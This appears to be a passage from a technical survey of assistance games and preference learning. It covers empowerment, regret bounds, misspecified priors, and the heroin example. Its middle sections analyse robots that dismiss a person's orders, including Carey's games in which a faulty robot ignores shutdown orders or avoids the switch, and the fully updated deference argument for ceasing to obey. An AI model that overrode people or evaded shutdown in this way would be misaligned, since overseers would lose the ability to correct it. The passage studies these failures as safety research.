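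*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the person's present action reduces uncertainty about $s^+$. If the person picks at random among the open doors, opening only B gives 0 bits, because there is no choice to make. Opening B and C gives 1 bit. Opening D as well lowers the figure to 0.92, because two of the three choices now have the same result. This version of the measure, effective empowerment, depends on how the person actually behaves, whereas earlier versions used the greatest influence the person could have.

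The assistant never estimates $\theta$, but the argument that it will be helpful still uses a prior. The proof assumes that the person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution with a mean of zero. This is the kind of prior under which an assistant acting on average reward has no reason to prefer one state to another. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability $\beta$. For $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1,

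$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $J$ is the person's expected return, averaged over the prior and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e \approx 2.72$. If $\beta = 1$ and the empowerment is 0.04 in natural units, the person's average return is at least 0.54. If $\beta = 10$, the same empowerment guarantees only 0.054.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, the person's actions cannot carry more information about future states than about the person's reward function. Second, a Boltzmann-rational person's actions give information about the reward function only to the extent that choosing well earns more reward than choosing at random. So if the actions have a lot of influence on future states, the person must be earning a good return. A flat prior does not prevent this, because the person chooses where to go and the assistant only makes the choice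 effective.

The guarantee covers an average over all possible reward functions, so some people could do badly. Raising a lower bound also does not necessarily raise the return. The guarantee requires $\gamma$ close to 1, while the standard assistant in the experiments used 0.9. With a different prior, the objective needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, so the designer must again estimate what people want.

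The experiments used simulated people. In a grid world, the assistant moved blocks out of the way of someone trying to reach a goal. With two blocks, the new method did about as well in the end as an earlier empowerment method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and the earlier method fell below an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then used Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a partner trained to imitate human play. The average scores were:

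| Kitchen layout | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method won in all three kitchens, but the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak competitor. It did about as well as random play in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results show that maximising empowerment can produce useful help, but not that it beats competent inference of the person's goal. In another task, Du added empowerment to an assistant that shared control of a simulated landing craft, and landings improved for every simulated pilot except a "laggy" one, whose landings stayed about the same.

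One of the assistant's habits in Overcooked shows how not knowing the goal can limit its help. After its partner put an onion in an empty pot, the assistant followed its lead and added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. An assistant that knew the partner wanted finished soup might have filled the second pot first.

People also often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday; an assistant that maximised empowerment might work against that decision. It might also work against a gambler who wants help locking an account. When people want different things, someone has to decide whose influence the assistant should increase. A designer could also reverse the objective to make a chosen person less powerful. The assistant has to observe the person's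 actions and learn by trial and error, and its mistakes may harm real people.

### Learning over many rounds without a prior

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the prior and have the person and the assistant play repeatedly. An adversary fixes a sequence of preferences $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_T$ before play begins. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then see their shared reward, a number between 0 and 1. This feedback is a substantial addition, because the assistants in the kitchen and off-switch examples could learn only from the person's behaviour.

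As there is no distribution over preferences, there is no expected reward to maximise. The researchers measure performance by assistance regret:

$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^R) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t)$$

This compares what the players earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what they would have earned under the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. Sublinear regret means the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

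The assistant keeps a separate learning algorithm for each action the person can take, and each algorithm learns from the rewards which reply works best. The person follows an algorithm that rarely changes what each action means, so the assistant has time to adapt. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy, the bound improves to about $T^{1/2}$, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

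No efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret for a larger $\alpha$ with a bound polynomial in the size of the game, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Suppose the person has $k$ possible signals and each of the assistant's actions satisfies some set of preferences. The players want to assign one action to each signal so that the actions together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing a solution better than about 63 per cent of the optimum is NP-hard.

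If the adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, even this guarantee fails. In some games with $M$ human actions, where $M$ is at least two and smaller than the number of preferences, the regret is at least $\frac{M-1}{2M+2}\,T$. This is one-sixth of a point per round for two actions, and it approaches one-half as $M$ grows. The players randomise independently, so in every round the adversary can find a preference that they will fail to coordinate on at least half the time. A real person's preferences are unlikely to change in such an adversarial way, but the positive results do not cover someone whose preferences shift in response to what the assistant does.

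The bounds also guarantee little in short interactions. No pair of players can lose more than one point per round, but if each player has ten actions, the $T^{3/4}$ bound falls below that level only after about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. The person would also have to follow the prescribed algorithm, which is a strong assumption about human behavior even though it involves no prior over preferences.

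An assistant can have low regret without being useful. Suppose there are a million equally frequent preferences, each needing a different reply, and the person has ten actions. The best fixed pair of policies can satisfy only ten preferences, so it succeeds in one round out of 100,000. An assistant could match that rate, and so have low regret, while being almost useless. If the person's preference stayed the same across rounds, they could combine several actions to identify it. Long interactions under a fixed preference are the usual setting for an assistance game, but the researchers leave them to future work.

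### Choosing for the worst remaining reward function

Repeated rounds are no help to an assistant that has a fixed set of data and must make one decision. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, and according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most methods simply pick one of them and proceed as if it were true. They propose to keep the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions consistent with the data, and to choose the option $x$ whose greatest possible loss is smallest:

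$$\min_x\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they have no distribution over $\mathcal{R}$. Hadfield-Menell's cautious robot compared its plans in a similar way.

In one example, an agent, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of item on a road. A learner must estimate how much more she values a policy of always moving right than one of always moving left. The true difference is 0.39, but the learner has only six pieces of evidence: one demonstration and five comparisons. These are consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. If the learner had picked an arbitrary reward function consistent with the evidence, the error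 could have reached 1.64.

The designer can use the method to estimate how much the missing information could matter. Here it could matter a great deal, because the range includes zero and the evidence does not settle which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no satisfactory worst-case solution. For those problems, the designer has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

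Ignoring probabilities can make an assistant too cautious. In the earlier example with $n$ goals, serving the right goal earns 1, serving a wrong one earns −1 and doing nothing earns 0. Compared with serving the true goal, doing nothing always loses 1, while serving a wrong goal loses 2. If the assistant cannot ask questions and there are more than two possible goals, it does nothing under the worst-case rule, even if one goal has a probability of 96 per cent and serving it would earn 0.92 on average. The assistant would still clear the worktop. The guarantee also depends on the true reward function being in $\mathcal{R}$, so a designer who does without probabilities still has to decide which preferences are possible.

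## Priors that leave out what the person wants

A designer can narrow a prior that is too broad to act on by ruling out preferences few people have, but this may also rule out what the person being helped wants. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each $\theta$ by a likelihood, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the designer gives the person's true preferences no probability, the assistant cannot learn them from any amount of behaviour.

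Suppose the kitchen assistant's prior covers only tea and coffee, at even odds, but the person is making a spiced soup, which needs boiling water and freshly ground spices. Over 20 occasions, the person reaches for the kettle 14 times and the coffee grinder six times. Under the earlier human model with $\beta = 1$, a tea drinker reaches for the kettle 88 per cent of the time and a coffee drinker 27 per cent. A tea drinker is about 307 times as likely as a coffee drinker to produce this record, so the assistant becomes 99.7 per cent sure of tea. After 100 occasions at the same rate, the odds on tea exceed a trillion to one.

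Tea explains the record poorly, because a tea drinker would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of using the grinder six or more times out of 20. But Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so the posterior concentrates on the least bad one as evidence accumulates.

### Support and weight

A designer chooses separately which reward parameters get any probability (the support) and how much each one gets (the weight). A low weight is a much smaller obstacle than a weight of zero. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so one that starts at one in a million needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, because $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$. In the kitchen, reaching for the kettle gives 1.7 bits of evidence for tea over coffee. If the assistant had started out almost certain of coffee, with a one-in-a-million chance of tea, 12 such actions in a row would be enough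 to reach even odds.

Evidence accumulates more slowly when two hypotheses predict similar behaviour. Suppose the assistant had given soup a one-in-a-million chance and correctly expected a soup maker to use the kettle 70 per cent of the time. Each action would favour soup over tea by only 0.17 bits on average, so the assistant would need to see more than a hundred actions before it considered soup as likely as tea.

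Including the unlikely hypothesis has almost no effect on expected rewards in the meantime. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can change the expected reward of an action by at most about two millionths. A designer can therefore include a wide range of possible preferences in the prior, as long as most of the probability is on a few likely ones. But the probabilities must sum to one, so at most a million hypotheses can have a probability of one in a million each.

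The assistant must also be able to represent the person's preference. Many systems describe a reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as a robot arm's speed and its distance from the table. If the person cares how close the arm comes to their body and no feature measures this, no set of weights can represent that preference. The designer has in effect given it zero probability without considering it.

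### Getting more evidence from one move

Some tasks are too short to provide 20 bits. In the block-building example, a robot that initially gave the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds built that shape whatever the person did. Lazarski and Fisac show that a robot with a different model of the person can recover in a single move if its prior gives the right shape any probability above zero.

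The low shape in the example needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, so a block at the side is only weak evidence for the low shape. The proposed robot instead models the person as expecting a literal-minded partner that occasionally makes mistakes. Such a person would put their block on top if they wanted the tall shape, because that would make the partner certain of the goal and therefore less likely to make a mistake. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as proof that the person wants the low shape.

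Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling sacrifices no reward. The robot can also compute its policy in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

The proof assumes perfectly rational players, and the example needs nearly rational ones. Suppose the low shape has a prior probability of 1 per cent, each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1. With the partner's error rate that Lazarski and Fisac use in most of their plots, a person who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 by signalling it. The robot would have to assume a rationality parameter of $\beta \approx 270$ before a block at the side made the low shape as likely as the tall one. If it assumes this but people choose between the two good moves at random, it will build the wrong shape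 for about half of those who want the tall one. The literal-minded robot would have failed only the 1 per cent who want the low one. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of sensitivity, but argue that their robot still gives people more control over the outcome.

### Missing and superfluous features

Better inference of this kind can compensate for a prior that gives the person's true preferences low probability, but not for one that rules them out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates what happens when a robot's model lacks some of the features that matter to the person. The game resembles a repeated off-switch game. In each round, the person sees ten possible actions and orders the robot to take one, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Ten features describe each action, and $\theta$ contains the person's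 weight on each feature. The simulation draws the features and weights from standard normal distributions. The person is noisily rational, with a noise setting equivalent to $\beta = ½$ in the Boltzmann formula.

Milli and colleagues measured a robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its autonomy advantage (the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying). With a correct model, the optimal robot's expected advantage is never negative. The robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only optimal orders. A person who makes more errors eventually gains more from this robot, but it takes longer to learn from their noisier orders.

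The researchers then varied the number of features in the robot's model from one to 20, while the person's preferences still depended on ten. The results were lopsided:

| Robot's model | Obedience | Advantage over always obeying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some features missing | Lower than it should be | Can be negative |
| All ten features | Falls as the robot learns | Positive |
| Superfluous features added | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, and eventually as large as with the correct model |

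An irrelevant feature does little lasting harm because the robot eventually learns that its weight is zero. But if the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about, sensible orders can look like mistakes. In an example from the same work, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. A person who orders the middle action presumably cares about something else, but a robot that acts on its own estimate will never obey that order.

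The robot in these simulations used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and uses no prior over the weights. The experiment therefore tests the effect of support alone. Even a robot that perfectly learned the weights on five of the ten features would earn only about 70 per cent of what the best actions are worth. Disobeying would earn more than obeying only if the person's own orders earned less than that.

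Milli and colleagues propose that the robot should obey at first while it tests its model. In their simulation, the robot follows all of the first ten orders. For each one, it also checks whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check, because it follows a first order whenever some set of weights would make that order optimal. If the robot fails too often, it stays obedient permanently. This robot did better than the original robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

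However, the test detects only large gaps. Ten random actions described by nine features are the corners of a nine-dimensional simplex, and each corner is the best choice for some set of weights. A robot missing one of the ten features would therefore pass the test every time. This hardly matters in the simulation, because nine features still capture about 95 per cent of the available reward, but in practice the missing feature could be the most important one, such as whether a cleaning product is poisonous.

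Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP that a robot whose prior leaves out relevant features can end up "confidently wrong". He concluded that whether a robot should obey or use its own judgement depends on how well its designer has identified those features. When the designer is unsure, he favoured a long initial period of general deference, because a prior broad enough to include the missing features takes more information to narrow down.

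### When an error removes the reason to shut down

A robot that disobeys because its model is wrong may also ignore an order to shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a series of small games in which this happens. In one, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely. The person knows $\theta$ and orders one of the two actions. If the robot takes the risky action, the person can still order it to shut down before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0.

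In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot computes the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$. This gives 2 or 54, both more than it could get from the safe action or from shutting down. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and then ignores the shutdown order. A faulty robot meets $\theta = 1$ in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Even if the robot does as well as possible in every other case, the average is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 2.5 = -1.05$, so the person would be better off without it.

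Carey notes that an error in the prior can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot has the correct reward function but gives $\theta = 1$ zero probability. It is sure that the risky action is worth 2, so it dismisses every order to stop as a mistake. A probability of one in a million would prevent this. If the robot assumes that the person picks an order at random 1 per cent of the time, each order to take the safe action is 199 times as likely when $\theta = 1$. Two such orders raise the robot's probability for $\theta = 1$ to about 4 per cent. It needs only 2 per cent to prefer the safe action, because so much is at stake. This calculation assumes that one mistaken order does not make another more likely.

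Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can then always order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot expects people to press the switch by mistake sometimes, so if it can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, it will take that route.

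Adjusting the rewards does not reliably fix this. If the designer makes shutting down very rewarding, working robots shut down too. The designer could instead make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from staying on. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so would slightly raise its reward, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.

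Obedience testing would not catch every error either. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it then performs the bad action forever.

These numbers are invented, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should rely on weaker assumptions than a correct prior and reward function. He proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that detects shutdown orders and can override everything else. The rest of the system would also need some small incentive to keep the module and none to disable it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within assistance games but does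 not construct one.

### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots fail because their models are wrong. If the model is right, an assistant should arguably stop deferring once it knows enough. In the off-switch game, the gain from waiting falls towards zero as the robot becomes more certain how good its plan is. Once the robot knows that the plan is good, asking for approval takes up the person's time and gives them a chance to reject it by mistake. In the obedience simulations, the person benefited from the robot's growing independence when the robot had the right features.

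The objection known as fully updated deference is that an assistant of this kind defers only in order to learn. Once it has learned everything it can from the person's behaviour, their orders give it no further information, so it has no reason to follow them. This is harmless if the posterior is correct. But if the prior left out the true preferences, the posterior may be just as narrow, so the assistant cannot use its confidence to tell whether it is right, and it will dismiss the person's protests as errors.

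When AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a similar point, Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, which would leave the assistant with something to learn. He added that if the inference was set up correctly and the uncertainty is really gone, the off switch is arguably unnecessary. He also said it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit.

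Drift in the person's preferences keeps the assistant uncertain only if the prior allows for it. If the designer assumes a 1 per cent chance each day that the preferences have changed, the assistant never begins a day more than 99 per cent sure of them. But the new preferences still come from the same set of possibilities, so an assistant that knows only about tea and coffee will give some probability to a switch to coffee and none to a switch to soup. More data does not help either, since the kitchen assistant only became more certain of tea. An assistant that stops deferring is therefore safe only if the designer has correctly specified the prior's support and the human model, and Carey argues that nobody should rely on that.

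### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot could instead look for signs that all its hypotheses are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by having the robot infer $\beta$, the person's apparent reliability, together with $\theta$:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

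If some hypothesis explains the person's behaviour well, the robot infers a high $\beta$ for it. If the behaviour looks almost random under every hypothesis, the robot concludes that its model is missing something.

In the soup example, the best explanation within the assistant's model becomes a careless tea drinker with $\beta \approx 0.42$. If each goal is paired with the $\beta$ that fits it best, the evidence for tea over coffee falls from 307:1 to about 5:1. The assistant still favors tea, but with much less confidence.

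Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways for a robot to respond when every hypothesis fits badly. If the robot and the person are working closely together, it can stop and ask. If it is carrying out a task and someone pushes its arm for no apparent reason, it can ignore the push. It can also keep planning with its updated belief. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely under every $\theta$, so observing the behaviour leaves the prior unchanged.

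The robot thus goes back to doing whatever is best under its prior, which means doing nothing only if the prior favours no action or the designer has made stopping the default. In their block-building task, Lazarski and Fisac leave out moves such as placing a block far from the others because these are far less likely under either goal. They expect that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

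Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights.
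- When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model could not represent, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.
- With a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the ideal path in the model went straight down. One demonstration could look noisy even though the model contained the right feature, but all 12 together identified it.

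The method also partly worked when people corrected the arm by pushing it. With data from another 12 people, the estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher for corrections that the model could explain. In one example, a person tried to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model contained only the distance to the table. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ wrongly changed its weight on that distance and began to move erratically. The robot that estimated $\beta$ largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly, but it still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

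The robot can fail to notice that its model lacks a feature if another feature in the model is correlated with the missing one. It can also wrongly conclude that a feature is missing when people demonstrate a goal imperfectly. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that behaviour alone sometimes cannot show whether a person is acting irrationally or cares about something outside the model. A richer model makes an omission less likely but harder to notice, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with such a model would need many varied examples to discover that no single hypothesis explains them all.

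## Why a prior over preferences also needs a model of human behaviour

An assistant can sometimes notice that none of its hypotheses fit a person's behaviour. But even a perfect fit does not show that it has found the right preferences, because people with very different preferences can behave the same way.

Suppose a person makes tea every afternoon for a month, although there is coffee in the cupboard. They may prefer tea, they may prefer coffee but always do the opposite of what they want, or they may have no preference and make tea out of habit. All three explanations predict tea every afternoon, so watching for another month would not show which is correct.

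### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. An assistant observes actions and other facts about the world, never the preferences themselves. These observations are evidence about preferences only if the assistant assumes some connection between the two, which Armstrong calls a bridging law. Two assistants with the same prior and the same observations can reach opposite conclusions if their bridging laws differ.

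To update on an action $a$, the assistant needs the likelihood

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \sum_p P(a \mid \theta, p)\,P(p \mid \theta)$$

where $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns preferences into behaviour. A prior over $\theta$ does not supply the last term. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on tea and coffee, and assumes a 90 per cent chance that the person acts on their preferences and a 10 per cent chance that they do the opposite. After one cup of tea, it is 90 per cent sure that the person prefers tea. After thirty cups it is still 90 per cent sure, because both remaining explanations predicted every cup. If it had given the two planners equal probability, it would have stayed at 50 per cent.

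Assistance games already contain a bridging law, the human model. Armstrong objects that these games depend mostly on this model and that the usual one is false. It assumes that the person knows their own reward function and acts on it rationally, or with some random error. He thinks it would be more accurate to assume that people are biased and have an imperfect idea of what they want, but this is too vague to calculate with. The designer would have to specify how people are wrong about their preferences, which biases they have, and what the assistant could do to a person before they no longer counted as the same person.

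Armstrong concludes that the assistant needs a joint prior, a probability distribution over pairs of a reward function and a way of acting. A joint prior can also represent links between the two. For example, under such a prior, people who love coffee can be more likely than others to avoid it in the afternoon.

### Why behaviour fits so many explanations

Armstrong bases his objection on a theorem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner. The pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the usual problem of too little data, they assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up yet.

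Even an observer who knows a human's whole policy $\pi$ cannot rule out any reward function $R$ from behaviour alone, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show how large the resulting loss could be. They measure the loss as regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

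Researchers usually get around results of this kind by favouring simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The second part of the theorem shows that favouring hypotheses with low Kolmogorov complexity does not solve the problem.

Take the shortest program that outputs a pair $(p, R)$ fitting the behaviour. One more instruction, which applies $p$ to $R$, makes it output $\pi$. A few further lines of code can then turn $\pi$ into any of these pairs:

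| Planner | Reward function | The tea drinker under this explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Does not care about anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest | Always does what they least want |

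All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. They are also useless to an assistant, because the first two imply that the person never makes a mistake, which leaves nothing to improve, and the third implies that every action is a mistake.

A similar argument applies to a sensible pair, one that describes the person's actual goals and biases. Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying $p$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the opposite preferences fit the behaviour equally well. The two programs differ in length only by the code for reversing signs. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a ten-bit difference would still give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but the programming language, rather than the person, could determine which pair was favoured. The proof also requires a "reasonable" language, because a designer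 could invent one in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the three in the table. A realistic planner has to include much detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple procedure for separating goals from biases. Even if the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior cannot reliably tell a person's preferences from their opposite.

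People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A designer can also give an assistant such assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality with a positive $\beta$, which excludes people who systematically choose what they like least. Laidlaw and colleagues trained human models on data from players. Preference learning is still possible under the theorem, but it requires some assumption.

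### The heroin example

In Armstrong's best-known example, an assistant gives a person heroin, and the person then asks for more. If the assistant assumes that people know what they want and mostly act on it, it will interpret the request as a preference for heroin, which is easy to satisfy. Armstrong argues that giving the person heroin is the optimal policy under that assumption.

Rohin Shah, who has worked on assistance games, replied that this depends on how the designer builds the assistant. In one design, an estimator updates its beliefs about the person by a fixed rule, and a separate actor maximises the reward the estimator calculates at the end. Shah agreed that this actor would steer the estimator towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. In an assistance game, however, the optimal policy maximises expected reward under the prior, and the true $\theta$ does not change during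 play. A Bayesian's present belief is the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it cannot expect an action to shift its belief in a chosen direction.

Suppose the prior gives a 10 per cent chance that the person wants the drug. Under the human model, people who want the drug ask for more 90 per cent of the time after a dose, and people who do not want it ask 10 per cent of the time. The assistant then expects a request with 18 per cent probability. Its belief that the person wants the drug would rise to 50 per cent after a request and fall to about 1 per cent otherwise. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these beliefs still average 10 per cent.

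Now suppose that almost everyone who has taken the drug asks for more, and that only the actor in the two-part design has this information. Before giving the first dose, the actor can predict that the estimator's confidence will be 50 per cent after one request and 90 per cent after two.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit an agent's influence over the reward function it learns. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent can discover it but not affect it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

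They illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the parents agree, the child gets the same answer from either one, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is independently equally likely to recommend either career, the child gains nothing on average by asking one parent rather than the other, but the choice can still determine the career.

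An assistance game is uninfluenceable by construction, because the assistant cannot change $\theta$. This supports Shah's point about steering, but it does not make the human model correct. Armstrong replied that an assistant that can already predict the effect of heroin will take the person's later requests for it as confirmation that the person likes it. The assistant does not need to trick any part of itself, because its bridging law implies that it is satisfying the person's preferences.

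A comment on Armstrong's earlier post *Heroin model* points out that two explanations predict the same behaviour: the drug replaced the person's preferences, or the person always had preferences that depended on whether they had taken it. The discussion also includes a harmless case with the same structure, in which someone who receives a single sock goes looking for another. To treat the sock and the heroin differently, the assistant needs prior assumptions about which changes in behaviour reveal a preference and which result from damage.

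Shah accepted that an assistant with the wrong human model could give someone heroin as an experiment, misread their request for more as evidence that they prefer it, and keep supplying it. He also said that if people's preferences change during the game, a policy that assumes fixed preferences is no longer optimal, and it is unclear what it would do. A designer can prevent steering by optimising the assistant as a single Bayesian agent, but correcting a misspecified game requires a better joint prior.

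### Learning biases along with preferences

Researchers have built joint priors for limited settings. In a simple case, Bobu and colleagues' robot inferred the person's reliability together with $\theta$. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) gives an assistant a prior over reward parameters and another over specific biases. The assistant recommends an action, the person does what they think best, and the assistant updates both beliefs together.

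In one experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half had an anchoring bias that meant they would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Without a model of this bias, an assistant might conclude that someone who refused to visit a distant museum disliked museums. Over 75 runs, an assistant that inferred whether the person had the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than assistants that assumed everyone had it or no one did.

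In a second experiment, simulated managers with a tendency to overestimate or underestimate demand decided how much of three products to make. The average scores were:

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Watch the person, infer rewards and biases, then take over | 165.6 |
| Give advice throughout | 185.5 |
| Automate with the true reward function | 187.6 |

When the person could contribute only a few actions, however, the best method was to automate from the prior alone.

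These results show that an assistant can usefully infer people's biases if the designer already knows what form those biases take. The bias was a yes-or-no variable in the first experiment and a single number in the second, and neither prior included people who always prefer the worst option. The same kind of model generated the simulated people and interpreted their actions, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong. They attribute much of the advantage in the day-trip experiment to people's freedom to ignore bad advice, which would help even if the assistant's inferences were poor.

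### People who are still learning what they like

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's actions but not the person's rewards. What the observer can learn about these preferences depends on how the person learns.

If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices tends to zero, it can learn which action is best. When the same choice recurs, it can predict that the person's latest action is the best one, and its total loss will be at most slightly larger than the person's. But under this assumption, no method can guarantee good estimates of the rewards. Someone who tries tea and coffee and settles on tea may never reveal whether they find coffee almost as good or undrinkable, and an assistant would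 need to know this if the tea ran out.

The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes than from one who always chooses the best option. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the observer can infer how much more they value one option than another from how often they choose each. With $\beta = 1$, someone who makes tea 88 per cent of the time values it by about 2 more than coffee. With $\beta = 2$, the difference is only about 1. To infer the strength of a preference, the observer therefore also needs to assume how noisily the person chooses, which $\beta$ describes.

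### Mistaking means for ends

Even a person who knows exactly what they want may choose something they do not enjoy. The tea drinker might love coffee but avoid it in the afternoon because it keeps them awake. An assistant that understood this could buy decaffeinated coffee, while one that thought the drinker preferred the taste of tea would buy more tea. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a similar example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health.

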